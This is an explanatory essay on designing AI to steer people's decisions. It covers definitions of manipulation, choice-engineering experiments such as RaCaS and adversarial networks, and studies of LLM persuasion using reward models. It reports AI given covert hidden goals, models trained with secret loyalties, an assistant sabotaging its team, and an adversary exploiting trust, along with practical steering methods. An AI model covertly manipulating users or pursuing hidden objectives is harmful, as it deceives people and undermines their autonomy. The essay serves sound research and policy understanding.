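# Could AI systems be designed to change how people decide, and what would their designers want?

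## What it means to design an AI system that changes people's decisions

AI chat assistants answer questions about what to buy, which treatment to try and what a new law would do. Hundreds of millions of people come across AI-generated text every day, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts worked on. Could a person, company or government build an AI system that moves other people's choices toward an outcome picked in advance, and if so, what would they want it for?

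*Steering* means moving a person's choice toward an outcome that someone else has picked, by any means short of force. The *designer* is whoever sets a system's aims: the company that develops it, that company's owner, a business that deploys it in a product, or a state that directs any of them. Parents, teachers and shopkeepers were steering people long before computers existed. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues argue in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) that AI changes the risk because a chatbot can adjust to each reply and work in small steps over a long conversation, while no human reviews most of what it writes.

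### Kinds of influence

*Persuasion* means changing someone's beliefs or behaviour through communication. A friend who compares the running costs of two cars and recommends the cheaper one is using *rational persuasion*, because you can check the figures and reject them. *Manipulation* steers people by bypassing or weakening their reasoning, often without their knowing. A father who sighs about spending the holiday alone until his daughter cancels her plans is manipulating her through guilt. *Nudging* changes how options appear but leaves them all available, as when a cafeteria manager puts the fruit at eye level. *Deception* deliberately causes a false belief, as when a seller winds back the mileage on a used car. *Coercion* uses threats, such as telling an employee to sign a petition or lose their job. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) defines coercion by the penalties that the coercer threatens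 to attach to a person's options, and Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn (2023), in *SHAPE*, add that a severe enough penalty removes an option in practice.

El-Sayed and colleagues treat manipulation as one kind of persuasion, and deception as one kind of manipulation. Other writers use "persuasion" only for the rational kind. That disagreement is only about words, but writers also disagree in substance about where manipulation begins.

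A surgeon who wants a patient to accept an operation can cite a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate. Both statements are true and mean the same thing, but some evidence suggests that patients agree more often when they hear the survival rate. Defenders of nudging point out that the surgeon has to put one of them first, so some influence is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) replies that planned influence may still be wrong even if unplanned influence is inevitable. Passengers on a packed subway car can't avoid bumping into each other, but that does not excuse a man who uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the door.

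Philosophers have proposed several definitions of manipulation, and each leaves something out. Some define it as hidden influence. That fits subliminal advertising, but a teenager nagging for a phone hides nothing, and many people would call the nagging manipulative. Others define it as trickery, which also excludes nagging and peer pressure. A third group defines it as pressure short of coercion, which covers the teenager but not the con artist. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, locates manipulation in relation to rational persuasion, deception and coercion. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his account, no set of conditions defines manipulation, and clear examples shade into harmless influence with no sharp boundary.

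Real conversations can mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound research on exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. They concede that the two are hard to separate in practice. This matters to anyone who wants to train a model or write a law to stop manipulation while allowing rational persuasion.

Much of the argument about AI systems concerns secrecy. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues separate secrecy of intent from secrecy of means. Someone scrolling through a social media feed may know that the company wants her to stay but not know which tricks keep her there. An assistant with a *hidden goal*, an aim that its user does not know about, conceals the intent itself. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user. This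 definition is easy to apply in an experiment, where the researchers wrote the objective, but much harder to apply to a commercial product whose objectives outsiders can only infer.

### Where a designer can act

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns the text so far into a prediction of what comes next. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers make one. In *pre-training*, they run the model over an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its prediction errors. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any text but is not yet very useful as an assistant. In *post-training*, developers shape the model toward chosen behaviour, for example by giving it good answers to imitate. They may also have people rate its answers and adjust the weights to make highly rated kinds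 of answer more likely, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Then they build the model into a product with a chat window, web access and filters.

A designer can intervene at four points along the way.

Design starts with the training data. Developers choose what to include and what to filter out, and the model reproduces views and habits from what remains, including some habits nobody chose. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) that models trained on internet text seem to pick up manipulative ways of writing, because people write that way.

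Post-training gives finer control because the designer chooses which answers to reward. A model rewarded for answers that users like may learn to flatter them. In experiments that Bengio and colleagues report, rewarding answers that had convinced a reader made models more persuasive.

The *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that a developer or deployer gives the model before the user's first message, and the user usually can't see it. Writing one doesn't require training the model and costs almost nothing. A shop that rents a model from a large developer can tell it in one sentence to favour the shop's own brand.

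The last point is the interface, including its layout, default choices, notifications, order of suggestions and paid placements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out variations of a platform's content and notifications and keeps whichever ones increase a target measure, such as purchases or votes for a certain candidate. Such a process can produce a manipulative design even if nobody chose one.

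The developer can use all four. A business that rents a model often controls only the prompt and the interface, and a state may use law or ownership, or shape the text that models later learn from. The four also differ in how easily outsiders can detect them. A system prompt is a readable document that can leak, but outsiders have to infer a preference trained into the weights from the model's behaviour, because it isn't stored as readable text.

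### Ability, tendency, effect and intent

People who talk about "manipulative AI" often conflate what a system can do, what it tends to do, how it affects people, and what its designer wanted. Researchers use *propensity* for how often a system attempts manipulation under given conditions, and *efficacy* for how much people's beliefs or behaviour change after they use it. Regulation has begun to distinguish some of these. The European Union's voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that they must always assess. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code covers a model's propensities as well as its capabilities.

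*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) shows why the separation matters. A Google DeepMind team ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using the company's Gemini 3 Pro model. Participants rated their view of a public policy, an investment or a food supplement on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then discussed it with the model for at least five exchanges, while others read cards slanted toward one side. Afterwards, everyone rated it again and could act on their view, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

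The model worked under one of two system prompts, both of which gave it the covert goal of arguing for one side. The first also included instructions to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, while the second instead included instructions not to deceive or invent misinformation. In the policy conversations, the model used at least one such tactic in 30.3% of its replies under the first prompt and 8.8% under the second. Both versions had a larger effect than the cards, but they did not differ significantly from each other in their effect on people's views of policy or willingness to sign.

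The pattern did not hold everywhere. The version with manipulative instructions strengthened existing leanings in more people on investments and reversed preferences in more people on supplements. The gentler version did worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences about supplements. Akbulut and colleagues counted the tactics only in the policy conversations, and their measure of efficacy includes any change of mind, even one that followed from a good argument. The result shows that counting manipulative replies cannot replace measuring effects, but it does not show that manipulation is useless.

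Bengio and colleagues collect experiments on how much AI systems can change people's beliefs. In an experiment with 2,190 people, three turns of conversation with an AI system lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points, and the change lasted at least two months. AI-written political propaganda moved readers by 21.2 points, close to the 23 points for real covert propaganda. In a trivia experiment with money at stake, AI systems shifted people's beliefs about the right answer by 17 points, compared with 9 for human persuaders. These effects are large for persuasion research, and newer models have since surpassed the ones tested.

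The evidence is much thinner outside the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues found documented attempts at AI-driven influence, but little systematic evidence that it is widespread or works better than what people write. AI-generated material made up only around 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media. They suggest that laboratory studies may overstate the effect because distributing a message often costs more than writing it, rival messages compete with it, and people have more reason to be careful with real decisions. The point about cost seems weaker for assistants than for propaganda, because a propagandist has to find an audience, while an assistant's users have already come to it with a question.

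*Intent*, the designer's aim of producing an effect, is the hardest of the four to observe. Effects are poor evidence for it. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) illustrates how far influence can depart from its author's plan with the example of Upton Sinclair, who wrote *The Jungle* to win support for socialism but instead created public demand for food safety standards. AI systems can also influence people without anyone planning it. Carroll and colleagues explain that training creates an incentive to influence people whenever this raises the reward, whether or not the designer foresaw it. For example, a video recommender rewarded for engagement may draw viewers into a long series that they finish mainly because they have already spent hours on it. If nobody intended this, it is a *by-product effect*.

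The word "intent" is also ambiguous here. Carroll and colleagues apply it to systems too, when a system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective, but they insist that designers remain responsible for safety. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several places where a court might look for an AI system's intent: the designers' aims, the product's purpose, the user's aims, or the foreseeable effects. Foreseeable effects are closer to negligence than to purpose, though some philosophers would still call the result manipulation if the designer took too little care to prevent it. That may be a reasonable standard for blame, but it doesn't show whether anyone wanted the effect.

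### What a designer might want

Money is the most obvious motive. Burtell and Woodside put worldwide advertising spending in 2021 at more than $700 billion, and a system that reliably moved purchases would be worth a large share of that. Bengio and colleagues report that many companies have begun placing sponsored content in AI chats or AI sales agents on their websites. Other designers want people's time. Xiaoice's makers explicitly tuned the architecture of the companion chatbot, which began at Microsoft, for longer conversations. Its sessions averaged 23 turns, compared with nine in text conversations between people.

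Political aims range from winning an election to keeping a population quiet. Burtell and Woodside imagine a virtual romantic partner that asks its user what he thought of a debate and then steers the conversation to cast doubt on one candidate. They cite the divine right of kings as an older example of an idea that keeps rulers in place.

Some designers mean well, such as a health ministry that might want more people to keep up with their vaccinations. El-Sayed and colleagues observe that many people seek out this kind of persuasion when they sign up for weight management or educational coaching. The conspiracy experiment arguably left its participants better informed. But a good purpose doesn't always make influence acceptable. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues count lack of consent among the reasons why influence may be wrong, and someone who hires a weight-loss coach has agreed to some pushing,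 while the user of a health app that secretly favours one treatment has not.

The most serious worry is that AI could put the power to manipulate people in very few hands. Noggle (2021) argues in *Manipulation in politics* that manipulation is a form of power because it gets people to do what they were not at first inclined to do. Political campaigns now depend on volunteers to knock on doors. Burtell and Woodside warn that persuasive AI could cut nearly all humans out of the work, shift influence toward whoever has the money, data and expertise, and change mass opinion faster than institutions can respond. According to The Decoder, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, lists personalised propaganda sustained over years among four technologies that autocracies could use to oppress their citizens in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, and he wants democracies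 to forgo uses of AI that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. A related fear is that someone could deliberately give a model a *secret loyalty*, a disposition to advance one actor's interests without disclosure. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have already trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, though experts disagree about whether security measures would stop anyone from doing this to a more capable system.

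How seriously to take these possibilities depends on the particular cases, and the same questions apply to each. How large was the effect, and was it measured against no message, a leaflet or a human persuader? Who chose which way to steer people, and why? What is the evidence for these answers? A randomised experiment can establish an effect and a leaked system prompt can show an instruction, but often the only evidence of what a designer wanted is what the system did.

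## Laboratory tests of engineered choices

The clearest cases of designed influence come from laboratory experiments in which researchers picked an option in advance, tried to steer people toward it and counted how often they succeeded. The researchers published their intent, so readers don't have to infer it. The open questions are how large the effects were and whether they would also occur outside the experiment.

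### The Choice Engineering Competition

Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, invited other researchers to compete at biasing people's choices. *Choice architecture* is the economist Richard Thaler's term for nudging people without changing what their options are worth. Choice architects work from rules of thumb, such as that first impressions count most. Dan and Loewenstein wanted to know whether a mathematical model of how people learn could do better. They called the use of such models *choice engineering*.

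In the competition's task, a person chooses between two options on a screen, A and B, 100 times. Some choices win a cent. The person learns whether each choice won, but not whether the other option would have. Each entrant had to assign exactly 25 rewards to A and 25 to B, and could decide only on which trials they appeared. A trial could carry a reward on one option, both or neither. The goal was to make people choose A as often as possible. The target was arbitrary and nobody profited from it, since the competition was meant to compare theories of learning. With no bias, people would choose A about 50% of the time.

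If entrants could have placed the rewards freely, they would have put them all on A. Because the rewards had to be split equally between A and B, entrants could only choose when each option's rewards appeared. Dan and Loewenstein compare this to running a weekly seminar with a fixed number of exciting speakers, where the organiser has to decide which weeks they should fill to keep attendance high all year. An obvious plan is to put A's rewards at the start and B's at the end, so that people form a good impression of A and seldom find out about B. But about 6 × 10^46 schedules satisfy the rules, and some may work much better.

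### From a model of the chooser to a schedule

A choice engineer first needs a stand-in for the human chooser. One popular choice is *Q-learning*, a simple model of learning from reward, which Suthaharan, Corlett and Ang (2021), in *Computational modeling of behavioral tasks*, set out for a task with two options. The simulated chooser keeps an estimate, Q, of what each option pays. After each pick it corrects the estimate for the option it picked:

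new Q = old Q + α × (r − old Q)

Here r is the reward, 1 or 0, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the latest result counts. The other option's estimate stays where it was, because the chooser has learned nothing about it. The two estimates then fix the probability of choosing A on the next trial:

chance of A = e^(β × Q for A) ÷ (e^(β × Q for A) + e^(β × Q for B))

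The number β sets how closely the chooser follows its estimates. The chooser picks at random when β is zero and nearly always takes the option with the higher estimate when β is high.

Suppose that α is 0.5, β is 3 and both estimates start at zero, so that the first choice is a coin toss. Four trials might then go like this:

| Trial | Reward placed on | Option chosen | Q for A afterwards | Q for B afterwards | Chance of A next |
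|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 0.50 | 0 | 82% |
| 2 | neither | A | 0.25 | 0 | 68% |
| 3 | A | A | 0.63 | 0 | 87% |
| 4 | A and B | A | 0.81 | 0 | 92% |

On trial 4 the designer used up one of B's 25 rewards while the chooser was picking A and couldn't see it. There was a 13% chance that the chooser would instead pick B, find the reward and become only 59% likely to choose A next. One trial earlier, that risk would have been 32%.

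A computer can repeat this calculation over all 100 trials. The designer runs a candidate schedule on simulated choosers, records how often they pick A, and searches for schedules that raise that number. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, the schedule found this way led Q-learning choosers to pick A 64% of the time, compared with 55% for the obvious plan of placing A's rewards first and B's last. They also trained a neural network to place each reward in response to the chooser's earlier picks, which raised the figure to 70%.

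These results depend on having the right model of learning. Schedules optimised for a different model did worse than the obvious plan on the same Q-learning choosers, with the fixed schedule scoring 53% and the adaptive one 52%. A designer who is wrong about how people learn may therefore do no better than one who uses no model.

### What CATIE adds

People don't learn quite as Q-learning predicts. In the formula, a reward always makes an option more attractive, and the effect fades as later results come in. Plonsky and Erev found a different pattern in *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* (2017). After a rare win from a risky option, people's tendency to choose it again starts relatively high, drops to a low point two trials after the win, climbs for about 15 trials and then falls again. They attribute this partly to people looking for patterns, since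 someone who has just won may suspect that another win is not yet due.

Their model is called CATIE, for Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration. The contingent average is the pattern-seeking part. A chooser using it looks back to earlier moments when the recent results were the same and favors the option that did best right after them, whereas Q-learning reduces the past to one number per option. If wins on A have tended to follow two blanks, two blanks now make A more attractive, although in Q-learning they would count against it. The model also assumes that people follow recent trends, repeat their last choice out of habit and occasionally try something else. According to *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching*, CATIE explains the same findings as earlier pattern-seeking models while assuming that people remember less.

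Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein published the results of the competition, which had more than 3,000 participants, in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025). They concluded that choice engineering was the most successful approach. The best schedule came from CATIE and, according to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), significantly outperformed both the Q-learning schedules and those that relied on intuition. This is probably because CATIE predicts more of what people do, so a schedule that works on simulated CATIE choosers also tends to work on people. The ranking alone can't show which part of the model made the difference.

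CATIE's victory over intuition was narrower than this account suggests. The competition had a second track for programs that adapt to each person as they go, and two neuroscience students won it with an idea about psychology and no mathematical model of the chooser. Their algorithm also beat every fixed schedule, so the claim for CATIE can hold only among fixed schedules. But the same students had also entered a fixed schedule built on intuition. In *Behind RaCaS*, an account of their work, they report that this schedule scored roughly 64%, not significantly different from the winner of the fixed track.

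### A pattern as bait

The students' winning program was RaCaS, short for Regularity as Carrot and Stick. When they tested their fixed schedules on colleagues, the colleagues kept saying they had worked out the logic. The students suspected that people enjoy being able to predict a reward, apart from the reward itself, and built a program to exploit this.

*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes a program meant to steer people toward option A over option B. At first, every second choice of A paid a cent. From trial 12 it was every third choice, later every fourth and then every fifth, before the gaps shortened again toward the end. Anyone who kept choosing A could spot the pattern and work it out again when it changed. Choosing B interrupted the pattern, which resumed only once the person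 had settled on A again. After ten trials in a row without a reward, the program switched to an easier pattern to draw the person back to A. It placed B's rewards at moments when the person seemed firmly committed to A, and any left over in the last trials.

People under RaCaS chose A 69.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected without bias. Only 262 of the competition's 3,521 participants were tested with RaCaS, split between two nearly identical versions that produced rates of 70.4% and 69.2%. Under the best fixed schedule, people chose A roughly 65% of the time. Individuals varied a lot around these averages. Some almost never left A, while others switched between the two options throughout.

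The steering cost people a little money. Players under RaCaS won about 25 cents on average, no more than they would have won by picking at random. Within that group, people who split their choices fairly evenly won 28 cents, and the rest won 24.6 cents. Most of the rewards the steered players missed were on B. They rarely chose B, and when they did they often won nothing, which gave them a reason to choose it even less.

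A woman who tries B several times, finds nothing and returns to A has reasoned sensibly. She is mistaken because the program arranged the evidence to mislead her. The experiment by Shani-Narkiss and colleagues does not show whether people were attracted to the pattern itself, liked a feeling of control or simply disliked uncertainty.

The effect was very large, at 1.16 standard deviations. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues compared it with a review of published nudges, in which the average effect was just 0.04 after correcting for journals' tendency to favour positive results. The comparison puts nudges at a disadvantage, though, because many of them have a single chance to influence a decision that people already have views about, while RaCaS had 100 chances to influence one that meant nothing to participants.

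### Training an opponent on a model of people

RaCaS came from an insight about psychology. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) showed in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* that a designer can automate that step too. They first trained a neural network to predict people's choices from records of how others had played a task. Then they trained a second network, the *adversary*, by having it play against the first one hundreds of thousands of times and rewarding it whenever the simulated person did what they wanted. Practising on humans would have been far too slow, so they tested only the finished adversary on real people, whom they recruited online.

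The first of their three experiments used the competition's task, with 25 rewards on each option. The researchers trained the model of the chooser on 484 people's choices and tested the adversary on another 157 people. Those people chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 50% for no bias. The simulated choosers had chosen it 76.4% of the time, so the adversary was less effective on humans.

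The adversary arrived at tactics much like those of the human designers. In simulations, it began with a run of rewards on the target, then gave them less often to save some for later. It used up the other option's rewards when the chooser wasn't picking that option. If the chooser switched away from the target, the adversary rewarded the target more often for a while. Some simulated choosers returned to the target whenever the other option failed to reward them, and the adversary placed a reward on the other option just after they left it.

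The second experiment tested attention. People saw 350 shapes and had to press a key for the common kind (90% of them) but not for the rare kind. The adversary could only change the order of the shapes, and it used one plan for everybody, regardless of their responses. The 139 people who faced its order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for a random order. That is almost a quarter more errors, but only about two extra in 350 trials. The adversary put more of the rare shapes late in the session, when people slip more often, but still spread them out, since a cluster would have made people more alert.

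In the third experiment, people played a ten-round trust game. Each round, the player received 20 units of money, worth a cent each, and could invest any number of them with a partner. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the partner decided how much to send back. Dezfouli and colleagues used two versions of the adversary as the partner, rewarding one for its own earnings and the other for ending the game with equal earnings on both sides. The selfish version, which played against 209 people, earned significantly more than either the fair version or a partner that repaid at random. The fair version, which played against 155, left a smaller gap between the players' earnings than either the selfish version or the random partner.

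The selfish version typically repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people trusted it and returned nothing in the last round. The fair version also made large early repayments when a player invested very little, because it could not even out the earnings until the player invested more. A cautious player might have had trouble telling in the opening rounds which version she faced, although the experimenters had given the two quite different goals.

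Training the adversary on the right model mattered here too. An adversary trained to exploit Q-learning reached only 58.1% against the model of human choosers, and the one trained on human data reached 55.2% against Q-learning.

The adversary's 70% and RaCaS's 69.8% come from separate experiments, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, a few hand-written rules did about as well as two neural networks. Much of the power to influence choices seems to come from the designer's control over the task, and the AI's sophistication seems to add less than one might expect.

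### Votes, careers and other real decisions

*Learning to Lie* (2025) describes an experiment slightly closer to ordinary decisions, in which 25 teams of people worked with an AI assistant. The assistant behaved normally for ten rounds and then tried to lower the team's score for 15 rounds. For 13 teams, it planned its attacks with a model trained on data, and those teams scored significantly below the level projected from their first ten rounds. For the other 12, it used a hand-built psychological model, and their drop could have been due to chance. The sample is small and the comparison relies on projected scores, but the result suggests that this kind of attack can also work through an adviser.

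Voting and choosing a career are much less like the button tasks. Each choice in those tasks was worth a cent, so people had little reason to think hard or to resent being steered. They also chose 100 times and saw each result immediately, which let the program learn their habits and correct its errors. A voter chooses a government every few years, and the effects of that choice are slow to appear, hard to separate from other events and open to argument.

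The designer would also need to control the outcomes of people's choices, as RaCaS did by setting when every cent appeared. No employer controls how all the jobs in an industry turn out, and a party that cuts taxes the month before an election can't stop newspapers from pointing out the timing. People also talk to each other. If a player who had stayed with A had talked after a session of RaCaS to one who had also tried B, the first could have learned that B paid too.

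Dezfouli and colleagues trained their model on hundreds of records of people doing exactly the task in question, but they warn that its predictions become unreliable when an adversary pushes people into situations that the records don't cover. They suggest testing, retraining the model on the new results and trying again. That works for a button task, and perhaps for an app with millions of users, but not for an election or someone's choice of profession, because nobody can rerun those.

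The experiments do resemble decisions outside the laboratory in one respect, in that people never learned what the other option would have paid. Similarly, nobody finds out what the losing party would have done in office or how life would have gone in another career. A bad early experience can put someone off a field for good, even if it was not typical.

The method fits best where people repeatedly make small choices and a company controls the rewards. A ride-hailing firm could time bonuses to influence whether a driver does one more trip each night. An app could similarly influence its users by timing when they see something they enjoy. Such choices can add up, since a person whom rewards have drawn to one news app a thousand times will read different news. Changing someone's vote this way would be slow and indirect compared with having a chatbot argue with them, and none of these experiments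 tested it.

### Uses and safeguards

The researchers mostly had helpful uses in mind. *Paper of the Month, July 2019* (2019), a summary from ELSC, the brain research centre where Loewenstein works, says that better models might serve the aims of choice architecture, such as saving for retirement, paying taxes on time and eating better. Dan and Loewenstein suggest that similar methods could find better ways to teach skills. The same training can also produce cooperation, as it did in the fair version of the trust game.

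Shani-Narkiss and colleagues warn that an ill-meaning company could appear to satisfy the strictest rules while steering people against their interests, and that the belief that nudges hardly work may help it avoid scrutiny. In the competition, for example, an inspector who counted the rewards would find 25 on each option and might conclude that the game was fair. Hebrew University reports that the researchers consider ethical frameworks essential.

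Disclosure is the most common remedy. In *AI Is Learning to Manipulate Us, and We Don’t Know Exactly How*, Dezfouli told Hurt that the outcome depends on how responsibly people design and deploy such systems. His employer, the Australian research agency CSIRO, had worked with the government on an ethics framework for AI. One of the framework's voluntary principles is that people should be able to understand when an AI system is guiding their choices. Hurt also quotes Shane Saunderson, who studies how people interact with robots. He thinks users should at least know who is behind a system, what its goals are, which tactics it uses and what data it has.

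George, Iyer and colleagues, in *Attractor Inversion*, propose a check that doesn't depend on the company's honesty about its aims. An auditor fits a small neural network to the record of each user's choices, works out where that user's preferences settle when a choice goes unrewarded, and flags anyone whose preferences have drifted outside the normal range. In their analysis of adversarial experiments, 36% of people resisted the steering, and people's earlier behaviour partly predicted how susceptible they were. A designer could use such predictions to find easy targets. The auditor would need detailed records of what users chose and what they received, which the company running the system usually holds.

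## Language models trained to persuade

The programs in the button tasks steered people by controlling which choices paid. A chatbot usually has only words, so a designer who wants more influence has to make them more convincing. The largest experiment on how convincing they can become comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, and several universities. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models try to change the political views of 76,977 people in Britain. They published the results in *Science* in December 2025 as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*.

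Each participant rated their agreement with statements about a political issue on a 0–100 scale, discussed the issue with a model by text, and then rated the statements again. The model's prompt gave it one of 707 stances to argue for and one of eight strategies, picked at random. The researchers balanced the stances politically because they wanted to measure persuasion, not promote a side. Participants earned a fixed fee and could leave after two exchanges, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

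The effect is the difference between these people's average rating afterwards and that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. An effect of 10 points means that average agreement was 10 points higher on the 100-point scale, not that one person in ten changed sides.

The average version of the chatbot had an effect of 9.4 points, and conversation accounted for part of this. A 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and talking with the same model added another 2.9.

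### What raised the effect

Hackenburg and colleagues compared several ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Comparison | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in pre-training | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o as of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Reward model added to open models | 2.3 |
| Reward model added to commercial models | 0.6 |
| Open models trained to imitate successful conversations | 0.3 (may be chance) |
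| Prompt to use facts and evidence instead of a plain prompt to persuade | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

Model size increased persuasiveness less than many people had feared. When the researchers applied the same post-training to open models, whose weights anyone can download, a tenfold increase in computation raised persuasiveness by 1.8 points. Among commercial models, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness. The two versions of GPT-4o were about equally large but differed in their post-training, and the gap in persuasiveness between them was bigger than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation. OpenAI does not disclose its post-training methods, so the gain may have been a by-product of some other aim.

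Personalising the messages had surprisingly little effect. People have worried about messages tailored to each individual since the data firm Cambridge Analytica became notorious for its supposed targeting of voters in 2016. In some conversations, the model received the person's starting opinion and their reasons for it. In others, the researchers also trained the model on details such as age, ideology and party. None of these methods added more than one point.

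Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the best model, prompt and training would have a persuasive effect of 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed with the stance. A designer who combined them could therefore get about 70% more persuasion than the average version in the study produced. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

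### How a reward model picks replies

A designer can easily tell a model to be convincing, but also needs a way to find out which replies convince people. The researchers had 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade someone, with ratings of the person's belief before and after. They used these to train another copy of GPT-4o to predict, from the conversation so far, how much the person's belief would change. This copy is the *reward model*, a model that scores another model's output.

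Suppose a man writes that he opposes a rent cap because landlords would sell their properties. The chatbot drafts at least 12 replies. One might cite figures on rents and house sales, another might tell a story about an evicted tenant, and a third might concede the point and change the subject. The reward model scores each draft by how much it is likely to change his opinion, and the software sends him the top one. When he answers, the process repeats using the longer conversation. All the improvement comes from discarding lower-scoring drafts, so the chatbot's weights never change.

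A little statistics shows when this works. If the real effects of the drafts follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, and the reward model's scores correlate with those effects at *r*, then the chosen draft out of 12 beats an average one by about

1.63 × *r* × *s*

The gain shrinks if the reward model predicts badly or if the drafts are all alike. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect the second problem in commercial models, whose answers vary less from one attempt to the next. They also think their method could do better, because it only compared drafts written under the same strategy and never, for example, a story with a list of figures.

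In the July 2025 preprint of their study, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, had a persuasive effect of about 6 points without a reward model and 9 with one. The reward model made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A company can build safeguards into its own model, but they don't restrict someone who downloads a free model and adds a reward model to it. That person would still need thousands of conversations with measured outcomes, which are harder to get than the model itself.

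### Against champion debaters and canvassers

Until recently, the evidence suggested that language models persuade people about as well as other people do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no overall difference (0.02 standard deviations), though individual results varied widely. However, its search ended in May 2025, and five of its 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Seven of the comparisons tested a single written message, which the AISI experiments found less persuasive than conversation.

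Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested newer models against much better opponents. Their four experiments, funded by AISI, involved 6,923 people who did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. Some human persuaders were ordinary members of the public, and others were selected through a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The researchers also hired 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and 19 professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations. The debaters chose the policy questions for everyone, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

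| Persuader | Effect in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tournament performers | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | 12.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching and practised against the AI that had beaten them. They could open any of their old conversations and see what it would have written in their place. Their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Among people who had opposed the stance they heard, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

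When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the coached debaters did just as well. Without those limits, a debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while a model produced 294 words in under a second. So the models seem to have won mainly because they could write so much more in the same conversation. That advantage is specific to text, and experienced canvassers might do better face to face.

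People can change their answers in a survey without giving anything up, so the last experiment used real money. The researchers worked with AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. After talking with one of the firm's canvassers or with Claude Opus 4.6, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence per person and the AI by about 21 pence. The researchers had prompted the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

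The donation result matters because a change of opinion does not predict a change of behaviour very well. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested AI persuasion on 14,779 people, with outcomes that included signing real petitions and giving to charity. The models had sizable effects on actions, but the researchers found no correlation between these and the effects on attitudes. All eight strategies aimed at behaviour produced more action than the best strategy for changing opinions. Researchers therefore cannot convert a 10-point change in attitude into a number of votes.

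### Why facts persuade and accuracy falls

In the *Science* study, providing facts and evidence was the most persuasive of the eight strategies, which included storytelling. Deep canvassing, which relies on listening and exchanging personal experiences, did worse than a prompt with only the instruction to be as persuasive as possible. With the factual prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, against fewer than 10 with other prompts. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

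The experiments with debaters found a similar pattern. Unrestricted models made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed ones about 12, and the groups of humans and models that made more claims also persuaded more. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons, which their data can't distinguish. Each claim may persuade people a little more, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that a particular person cares about, or people may take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

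The number of claims does not fully explain persuasiveness. The slowed models made roughly 12 claims to the coached debaters' four or five, yet only tied with them. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations about conspiracy theories, telling the AI to be brief halved the length of its messages and cut the number of claims by about a third, with no credible loss of effect. Telling it to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument made it about 7 points less effective. Some facts seem to be essential, but the value of adding more may depend on the subject.

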